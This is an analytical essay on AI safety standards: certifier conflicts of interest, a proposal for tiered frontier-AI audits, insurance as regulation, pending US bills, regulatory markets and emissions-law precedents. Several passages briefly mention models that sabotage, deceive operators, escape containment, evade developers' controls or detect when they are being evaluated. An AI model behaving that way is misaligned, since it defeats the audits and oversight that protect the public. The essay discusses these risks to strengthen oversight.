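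An organisation that both writes a standard and sells certificates for it can have a financial reason to weaken the requirements, because easier ones bring in more customers. Demanding requirements protect the certificate's reputation, but buyers may need years to learn whether a certificate is reliable.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certify

Two AI standards that companies already use have very different owners. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international AI management standard that European committee members argued over. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks, such as issuing customer refunds, with some independence.

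| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | How an organisation manages its AI work | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who owns the standard | ISO and IEC, which sell copies | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance |
| Who approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies separate from ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Who tests the AI | The company being certified | AIUC |
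| Who pays for certification | The company being certified | The company being certified |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have a process for testing its systems but does not set a minimum score for models. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model and keep its certificate, provided it had assessed the danger and accepted it under its own rules.

AIUC-1 tests the AI's behaviour more directly. AIUC attacks each agent in thousands of simulations and repeats its technical tests every quarter. According to the description of *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't".

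But AIUC has a financial interest at almost every stage. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The first auditor it accredited was Schellman, whose chief executive criticised the accord's vague wording on auditors. Outside auditors mostly handle the procedural side. BSI, for example, says on its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page that it assesses a client's governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

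AIUC-1 doesn't define an "AI agent", so a company seeking certification can decide which of its products to submit and which tools and data to include. The company also picks its auditor. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used certification for companies that handle customers' data.

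AIUC's founders reply that its insurance business gives it a reason to be strict, since it would lose money if certified agents caused expensive accidents. That is an advantage over a certifier that only collects fees. But the incentive is weaker if AIUC bears less of each loss itself, and its insurance is tied to Lloyd's of London, a market where other insurers can take on part of the risk. The incentive is weak for harms that rarely lead to a claim, such as an agent that slightly misleads a million people.

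Investors have their own interests in the scheme. AIUC raised $15 million when it launched in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). One of its backers is Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models power many of the agents that AIUC might certify. A public register of interests should list connections like this one, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has influenced the standard.

Some evidence suggests that easily checked procedures crowd out tests of what an AI does. Zeltser found that a company can meet some requirements in AIUC-1's safety and society sections with documentation alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some leading developers hire auditors for conventional computer security, but that outsiders much less often examine the security problems peculiar to AI. This could simply be because conventional methods are decades older. No study seems to show that a developer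 cut its safety testing after getting a certificate. The more likely harm is that customers treat a certificate for good management, or for one agent, as proof that the underlying model is safe.

### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed plan for something better. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher who commented on the European code, led a group of 48 authors. It included Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, who helped draft that code, and also staff of METR, AIUC and other organisations that could earn money or influence from more auditing. Their list of what outside assessments lacked at the end of 2025 is still believable, because much of it is unflattering to their own work:

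- Most assessors could only send a model questions and read its answers.
- They seldom had more than a few weeks, and often had days.
- Developers sometimes changed a model during the tests without telling them, and often wouldn't promise not to train new models on the test questions.
- Published reports left out important details of the methods and sometimes the assessor's name.
- Assessors concentrated on models and rarely examined how the company made decisions. The authors knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.
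- Developers could refuse access next time, which gave assessors a reason to soften their criticism even when no money changed hands.

The proposal would make audits easier to compare by sorting them into four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Length | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
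| 2. Moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's workings, internal documents and staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to models, training data and records | Very sophisticated deception | Up to several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Full access, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

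The authors recommend level one for all frontier developers and level two as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced models. In January 2026 they counted among the first level-one audits METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR saw the full report, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. The authors expected level two to become practical by the middle of the year and thought levels three and four might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

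A leading developer could afford any of these audits, so cost is a weak excuse for choosing the lowest level. Secrecy is a better excuse, because a level-three auditor would learn information valuable to a rival or a foreign government. To protect this information, the proposal suggests secure rooms, monitored devices and contractual penalties for leaks.

The levels measure how confident an auditor can be, not how much a standard requires. Like an Illinois audit, a level-four audit could confirm only that a developer had kept an undemanding promise. Under the proposal, auditors would check companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. But the proposal acknowledges that existing regulations contain few substantive standards, and the best practice may come from the Frontier Model Forum.

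Under the proposal, an audit's conclusion would expire when the facts behind it changed. If a developer relaxed a filter or gave a model new tools, its certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the system again. This would address audits that become outdated soon after they are issued, although a developer that updates its products every week might find the repeated reviews burdensome.

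### Who would check the auditors

In accounting, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AI auditors would struggle to stay under such a limit. A firm that audited all six developers for equal fees and had no other income would get about 17% of its income from each. It could take on other clients, or regulators could set a higher limit, but a specialist with only two or three developers as clients would exceed almost any sensible limit.

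The proposal would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before working on each other's business. At level three, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. For all audits, the proposal calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to avoid depending on the client's money. It lists payment by insurers, large customers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but doesn't choose between them because there is little evidence on which works. The accord's auditors are due by the same date, and their clients will pay them.

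Auditors would qualify through an accreditation programme. All accredited auditors would need basic knowledge of AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and specialists could earn further credentials in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work under an accredited lead auditor. The aim is to recruit academics this way, which could quickly enlarge the pool of auditors and make it harder for developers to claim that they can't find one.

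A board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would oversee the auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to regulate the firms that audit companies on American stock markets. The PCAOB is a private non-profit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It writes auditing standards, inspects audits, and can fine auditors or bar them from auditing these companies. Only two of its five members may be accountants, and most of its money comes from fees that listed companies must pay by law.

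The AI version would have similar powers, and a government would give final approval to its standards. It would need members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and money from several sources. Several governments might also need the power to appoint and remove its members. Setting it up would probably take legislation, and some lawmakers already want government to approve the bodies that verify developers' safety.

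The paper asks for "significant" outside representation, which could mean less than a majority. As in the earlier example of a committee voting on hours of testing, outsiders would need a majority, which they have on the PCAOB, to be sure of requiring more than the industry accepts.

The PCAOB's record suggests that a board like this helps but doesn't remove the underlying conflict, because listed companies still pay their auditors. In 2023, its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. The accounting firm KPMG also hired some of the board's staff, who passed on confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 over this and other misconduct. An AI board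 would recruit from an even smaller group of experts, so it would need strict rules from the start on staff moving to the firms it oversees.

According to the proposal, heavy penalties could also lead auditors, who have far less money than developers, to refuse the riskiest companies for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. It suggests legally protecting auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted methods. That is sensible if the protection excludes false passes. Otherwise, auditors would lose one of their few reasons to report bad news.

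### Insurers as standard-setters

An insurer has a direct reason to want an honest audit, because it may have to pay for an accident caused by a problem the audit missed. If the insurer hired the auditor, an adverse finding would no longer put the auditor's next contract at risk. Insurers have written or encouraged safety standards before. In Fortune, AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist cites UL, a laboratory that grew out of the insurance industry to test electrical appliances, and the crash tests that car insurers developed.

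But insurance can also make people less careful, since someone else will pay for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 study, Cristian Trout asks when insurers prevent more harm than this effect causes. Trout works at AIUC, although the company didn't fund the research. He expects the best results under four conditions:

- The insurance covers catastrophes. An insurer can learn about small accidents by waiting for claims, but one disaster could bankrupt it, so it has to investigate beforehand. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as leaks from storage tanks seems to have made them more careful.
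- The insurer has a few large clients with large policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.
- The insurer specialises in the industry, and ideally its policyholders own it. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist owned by investors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets its prices partly by what the inspectors find.
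- The law makes clear who must pay, preferably without a long argument over fault. Otherwise, an insurer may find it cheaper to win lawsuits than to prevent accidents. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information about a client's security, and others have coached clients through box-ticking exercises.

Frontier AI could meet the first two conditions because it has a few very large companies and a risk of catastrophe. The other two won't arise by themselves, so Trout proposes that governments require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, and forbid them from using a pure captive, which is an insurer owned entirely by the company it insures. With a pure captive, the developer would be paying for its own accidents and checking its own work.

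AIUC's current business doesn't match these conditions well. It insures companies against failures of their AI agents, which mostly harm paying customers. By Trout's own analysis, insurers can add less in such cases, because customers already punish a company whose product fails them.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Trout co-wrote, takes nearly the opposite view. It predicts that insurance will be most useful for everyday risks from using AI, and less useful for the "fundamentally uncertain" risks of developing frontier models. The disagreement is largely about whether insurers can sensibly price something that has never happened. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers handle dangers they have already identified, such as a nuclear accident, fairly well, but not surprises. Before the September 11 attacks, they had not seriously priced terrorism on that scale. Frontier AI probably carries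 both kinds of danger, so insurers could set useful standards for a known one, such as the theft of a model's weights, long before they could for a model that deceives its operators.

One concern with an insurer owned by its policyholders is that the developers would again own the body that sets their standards. But unlike under a Standards Authority that only sets rules, each developer would have to help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to vote for strict inspections of its rivals and to accept them itself.

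Such an insurer would still have no financial reason to pay for precautions that only reduce losses above its policy limit. If the limit were $1 billion, a $1 billion accident and a $100 billion accident would cost it the same.

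## Bills in Congress that would put government in charge of standards

Voters can hold a government responsible for a whole catastrophe, including the losses above any insurer's policy limit. A government can also compel a developer that would never join a voluntary scheme. Four draft laws that circulated in Washington in the second half of 2026 would use that power in very different ways:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Trahan released a revised version in November.
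- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 3 December.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican.
- A draft that Anthropic circulated confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July version of FRONTIER as still in committee. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but the Democrats behind most of these bills will then be in the majority and could reintroduce them.

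### Who would write and check the rules

The table draws on two articles in Transformer, a newsletter that favours strong AI regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three congressional texts, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines Anthropic's draft.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
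|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | No binding federal ones | A model needs federal approval before release | The government writes them, and they bind | The Commerce Department may not write any |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private evaluators, who need no licence |
| Who can stop a release | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
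| Stronger state laws on frontier AI | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force | Overridden |

The SAFE AI Act would take the most control away from developers. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer released it or used it internally. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

This bill is the first of these to deal directly with the speed of AI development. The government's AI centre could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. The centre could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. In Gan's model of racing developers, safety rules lost much of their effect when companies could still speed up, so the power to limit speed could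 matter more than any single test.

MONITOR would require developers to obtain approval for each model, much as drug companies do for each medicine. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It would let the government stop a dangerous model but would not set binding safety standards, so a company might not learn what level of risk is unacceptable until officials intervene.

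SAFE's main drawback is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, they would start in September 2028, eight months after Illinois begins requiring audits.

### The fight over state law

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill with preemption, according to LawAI, a research group on AI and law. Trahan eventually agreed, and said the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act. In June they published a long discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and seven weeks later they turned its section on frontier models into FRONTIER.

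The July bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally have kept their power over how people deploy and use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself.

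Obernolte has not signed on to the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. She may have lost his support by changing the bill's approach to state law, since preemption had been his goal. But at least one other Republican, Maloy, supports the SAFE AI Act, which also sets a federal floor instead of preempting state law. Maloy said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the act leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

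There is a decent argument for preemption. A developer can hardly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may in practice set the rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Several states could also demand slightly different audits of the same model. But preemption isn't worth it if the federal rules are weak or Congress can't update them. In November, California announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A federal law like the July bill could have blocked at least the monitors.

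### What Anthropic's draft would change

Under Anthropic's draft, private evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its models for catastrophic risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

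To stop the model, Commerce would then have to show a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators.

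"Imminent" could be the hardest part to prove. Suppose tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The harm might be enormous, but nobody could say whether a terrorist would try it next week or in three years. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent while the company's experts called it speculative.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, pointed out that the draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. It would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

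Critics also attacked the lack of licensing for evaluators. They could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Anthropic's reply mostly concerned state law. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems, but he did not promise licensing for evaluators.

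Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the July version of FRONTIER in some respects. It has good provisions on companies' security, and it covers models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. Fear of the government may also explain the demand for a court order, since Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". But the draft could have protected companies from arbitrary orders without making every order wait for a court. For example, it could have let Commerce halt a model for 14 days and required a judge's approval to extend the halt.

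### Private verifiers and the idea of a regulatory market

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies, approved under a law, that check whether developers meet safety requirements. The idea owes much to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. They proposed a system with four steps:

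1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it.
3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Officials would not have to know the best way to test a model, because private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Britain regulates lawyers in a loosely similar way, with a public board overseeing several professional regulators.

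Clark and Hadfield illustrated their proposal with commercial drones whose vision systems an attacker might fool. Drones suit the idea because a government can count crashes and compare private regulators on the results. It can't count catastrophes that have never happened, so for frontier models it would have to judge the private regulators by the tests they use. To do that, the government would need much of the technical knowledge that a regulatory market was supposed to make unnecessary.

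Clark later co-founded Anthropic. His paper relied on licences to keep private regulators honest, but the draft his company circulated seven years later includes no licences.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, turned the idea into a voluntary scheme. Under the original bill, the state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a model's certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the certificate that was easiest to get, because any certificate would have provided the same defence.

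The draft Great American AI Act would have made verification compulsory for the most powerful models. The government's AI centre would have decided what level of risk was acceptable, with advice from national security agencies and outside experts. Verifiers would have monitored developers continuously and reported to the centre at least twice a year. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares their work to a crash test because they would have examined the product itself as well as whether the company had kept its word.

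The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the verifiers but sets no binding federal standards, so it omits the first of Clark and Hadfield's steps. Two honest verifiers could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was safe enough without either breaking a federal standard.

Fathom, a non-profit that promoted SB 813, also supports FRONTIER. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and that competing verifiers, accountable for real-world results, would work better. Verifiers could update a test faster than Congress, but whether competition would improve the test depends on what verifiers must do to win business.

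### Would developers choose the most lenient verifier?

A developer has a large financial reason to prefer a quick check. Suppose one licensed verifier takes two weeks to examine a model and another takes six. In August 2026, Anthropic was taking in about $1.25 billion a week. If each week of delay cost it only 4% of that, choosing the slower verifier would cost an extra $200 million, far more than either verifier's fee. Anthropic's rule that payment can't depend on the result would not remove this incentive, because a verifier could still win business by being lenient.

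Credit ratings show how badly such a market can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators formally recognised a small number of rating agencies. Banks that created mortgage securities could choose which agency to pay for a rating. A Senate investigation later found that more than 90% of the top-rated subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk status. Some careful raters would also have failed to foresee the collapse in house prices, but the investigation found that agencies had feared losing business if their ratings were too strict.

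The July version of FRONTIER would have set up licensing for verifiers. Licensing would keep out firms with no expertise, and a licence could set a minimum amount of testing. But developers could still choose whichever licensed firm did the least testing. If the minimum were three weeks, a verifier that took five weeks would probably lose clients.

Assigning verifiers would remove that choice. Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest under a package of reforms that included assignment and surprise re-checks. But verifiers would no longer compete for customers, and competition was the main attraction of a regulatory market. A regulator could preserve some competition by assigning more work to verifiers whose findings re-checks confirmed, so that they competed on accuracy.

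Industry may resist assignment more than licensing. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to the banks that needed ratings. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it.

Withdrawing a bad verifier's approval is hard because the regulator has to catch the verifier first. If a careless verifier passed models that together created a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, it could expect to operate for about 50 years before a catastrophe happened. To find the problem sooner, the regulator would have to repeat some of the verifier's tests.

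Withdrawal could also leave too few verifiers. If there were only three, removing one would leave about a third of the work to the other two. A verifier that knows it is hard to replace has less to fear from its regulator. Accounting had this problem after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left four large international firms. When KPMG avoided a trial over illegal tax shelters in 2005 through an agreement with American prosecutors, many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the number to three.

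The best answer seems to be for a regulator to assign verifiers and re-check them, with licensing useful mainly as the entry requirement. But none of these measures makes up for a missing standard, because verifiers still need to know how much risk is too much.

### Which developers support which text

OpenAI has endorsed FRONTIER's requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This doesn't necessarily mean it supports Trahan's decision to let states go further. A company might accept a federal audit to avoid stricter state rules, but object to facing both.

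OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would require the government's AI centre to evaluate each frontier model before release, but would not let it block one. If the centre missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, concludes that this requirement would have real force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

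Anthropic told Politico that its draft represented a policy framework it had promoted since June. Amodei also called that month for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the FAA can ground an aircraft by its own order, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019, and a manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner without the agency's approval. Anthropic's draft would give the Commerce Department neither power.

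The leak is unusually good evidence about what a developer wants, because it lets outsiders compare confidential wording with public statements. It shows that Anthropic wanted mandatory outside evaluation but much less government control than the comparison with aviation implied. Anthropic would also have accepted requirements that the July version of FRONTIER lacked, so the leak doesn't show that the company wanted no effective regulation. It may have preferred evaluators to officials because it distrusted this administration or because it wanted to avoid delays, and the wording of the bill fits both explanations.

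### Can the government do the work?

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for compulsory AI testing by the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Government evaluators don't need a developer's repeat business, and they can use secret information that private firms usually can't. For example, officials who know how nuclear weapons work can recognise a dangerous answer that a civilian tester might miss.

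The number of testers needed is realistic. If six developers each released five important models a year, and each model took ten people six weeks to test, the government would need about 40 full-time testers. Checking every model that companies use internally might require several times as many. The harder problem is recruiting them, since developers would pay them far more. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the July bill, makes the related complaint that the bill's text did little to set up the body that would run the system.

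If too few testers join, the deadline rule becomes crucial. An overworked agency would let an untested model through under OpenAI's approach, but could hold up a safe model for months if it had no deadline. A reasonable compromise would let the agency extend a deadline once if it published its reasons, and indefinitely if early tests had found something dangerous.

Government testers would also depend on developers for information. The FAA had long let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the company's own aircraft. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency about the plane's flight-control software. FAA officials had the legal power to reject the aircraft, but they didn't know enough about it to use that power well.

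Placing evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, should make it harder for companies to hide things from them. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. Evaluators would still need the right to see every model and to read records made as events happened. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without such records.

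Evaluators who share an office with developers for years may also start to sympathise with them or hope for a job at the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and normally moves them after at most seven years. A two-year limit might be more sensible for AI companies, because a model can become obsolete within months, although each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

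The risk of political pressure is a more serious objection. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order stating that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new AI models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's later actions amounted to a licensing system. If so, companies already face government control over releases without clear criteria or a reliable way to appeal. MONITOR would give that control a basis in law, which could make it more predictable. But a president could still press officials to approve a favoured company's model quickly and find reasons to delay a rival's.

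All four texts would give the main role to the Commerce Department, which creates a further conflict because the department's job includes promoting American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate commission, largely because critics thought it had put promotion first. An independent agency with commissioners from both parties would be better protected from this conflict and from White House pressure, but it would take longer to set up.

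Government rule-making is slow even when everyone agrees on the goal. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A similar dispute over "critical safety incident" or "meaningful human oversight" could make an AI law unenforceable for years. Congress could reduce this risk by writing temporary definitions into the law, which would apply until the agency replaced them.

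## Ways to make standards demand more than current practice

Putting officials in charge of a standard doesn't guarantee that it will require more than developers already do. Officials can write current practice into law, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so.

Companies have at least tried their current practices, whereas a new precaution may fail or cause other problems. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) gives the example of the first national limits on American car exhaust, which began with 1968 models. Carmakers met the limits mostly by adjusting engines. Some of these changes made cars drive worse and use more fuel, which encouraged people to tamper with the controls. An AI rule could fail similarly if it required a filter that also blocked vaccine researchers, who might then switch to a model with no filter.

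Mistakes in early rules can also last. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices about technology and governance can shape a system for decades, as happened with the internet. Developers also usually know better than officials which measures are feasible. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) point out in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that a regulator that misjudges what an industry can invent may force it to develop something that costs too much or doesn't work.

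Bommasani and colleagues describe the problem as an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. If policymakers act on limited evidence, their measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait for stronger evidence, they could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". A standard that follows current practice is closer to waiting, since it doesn't require the leading developers to change what they do.

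Current practice is a riskier guide in frontier AI than in aviation, where decades of crashes have exposed practices that don't work. Frontier AI is too young to have such a record, and its developers choose their precautions while racing one another. Even developers with poor precautions could easily go a few years without a catastrophe.

Current practice also doesn't show what an industry could do if it had to. In the 1950s, a Los Angeles County official wanted to require emission controls on new cars. The county's lawyer advised that any such rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market. But carmakers largely decided when a device would reach the market. By 1957, their own researchers considered catalytic converters the most promising way to clean exhaust, according to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979). In 1964, California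 certified three converters from outside suppliers as practical and affordable, but the carmakers fitted other devices of their own instead. The US government later accused them of conspiring to keep emission controls off the market, and the case ended in a settlement, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

In 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut three pollutants by 90%, although nobody knew how. This was a technology-forcing standard, meaning that it set a deadline for a result that no technology in widespread commercial use could yet deliver. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's chief sponsor, said it should reflect what public health required, even if industries had to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

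| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | What finally applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 from 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 from 1981 |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could delay the limits by a year if carmakers had made good-faith efforts and still couldn't meet them. Five companies had applied for a delay by early 1972, and at public hearings they said the technology wasn't ready for mass production. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, disagreed. It had road-tested a converter that met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles, half the distance the law required. Ford replied that Engelhard had used special fuel and oil that drivers wouldn't be able to buy.

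The EPA also carried out its own technical assessments, which Vinsel describes in *Establishing the State of the Art*. It therefore didn't have to rely entirely on the companies that wanted a delay or on a supplier that would profit from a strict rule.

After a senior Ford executive warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy", the EPA granted a delay and set weaker interim limits for 1975. Amano (2016) reports in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* that two months later a major carmaker announced it could meet the delayed standards.

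Even the interim limits changed the industry quickly. The share of new American cars with catalytic converters rose from zero in the 1974 model year to about 81% in 1975. These first converters didn't remove nitrogen oxides. In early 1975, General Motors' head of environmental affairs dismissed a converter for all three pollutants as "a theoretical possibility." The following year, a Volvo fitted with one met the original 1976 limits. Volvo and Saab were trying to protect their American sales. Dexter thinks that without foreign competition, Congress might have weakened the limits further.

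Carmakers met the law's limits about five years late, except for its original limit on nitrogen oxides, which they still had not met by then. The law still cut emissions much more than a rule based on carmakers' 1970 practices would have. Cars today are 99% cleaner than they were in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), although part of that improvement came from later, stricter limits.

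Safety rules for the same cars were less successful. In 1970, the federal road safety agency ordered carmakers to protect front-seat passengers automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant installing airbags. But carmakers didn't have to put airbags in every new car until the late 1990s. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that how an agency implements such a rule strongly affects the outcome. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, but only Congress could give carmakers more than a short delay to the emission limits. Lee and colleagues think the complexity of the technology mattered too.

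Compliance with the emission limits was also easy to measure, because a laboratory could run a car through a standard test and weigh what came out of the exhaust. Carmakers could argue that the limits were impossible to meet, but it was much harder for them to falsely claim to have met them. Under the system the National Research Council describes, a carmaker can't sell a model without government approval, and regulators can order a recall if cars already on the road fail their tests.

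Companies can cheat even on a precise test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the official test and turned on full emission controls only while it was running. Researchers had found the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. AI regulators may face a similar problem even when developers are honest, because Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. Regulators should therefore check how models behave in ordinary use as well as in formal tests.

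### Japan's Top Runner programme

Since 1999, Japan has used the best product on the market to decide how efficient everyone else's must become. *Top Runner Program* (2015), a guide to the scheme, explains how it works:

1. Officials and industry measure the energy efficiency of every product in a category, such as televisions of a certain size.
2. They take the most efficient product and add any further improvement they expect from new technology.
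3. They set that level as a target for three to ten years later.
4. In the target year, each manufacturer's products must meet the target on average, weighted by sales.

The process then repeats. Japan's earlier targets relied on what manufacturers told officials they could achieve. Under this process, manufacturers can't easily call a target impossible, because one of them already sells a product that meets it.

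The guide excludes some unusual products, including those sold at a loss to improve a company's image. Otherwise a manufacturer could set the target with a product that nobody could afford to sell in large numbers.

Siderius and Nakagami (2012), in *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS*, compared the expected gains in efficiency with the results. Some examples are:

| Product | Period | Expected gain | Actual gain |
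|---|---|---|---|
| Small home air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 63% | 68% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 31% | 55% |
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 31% | 73% |
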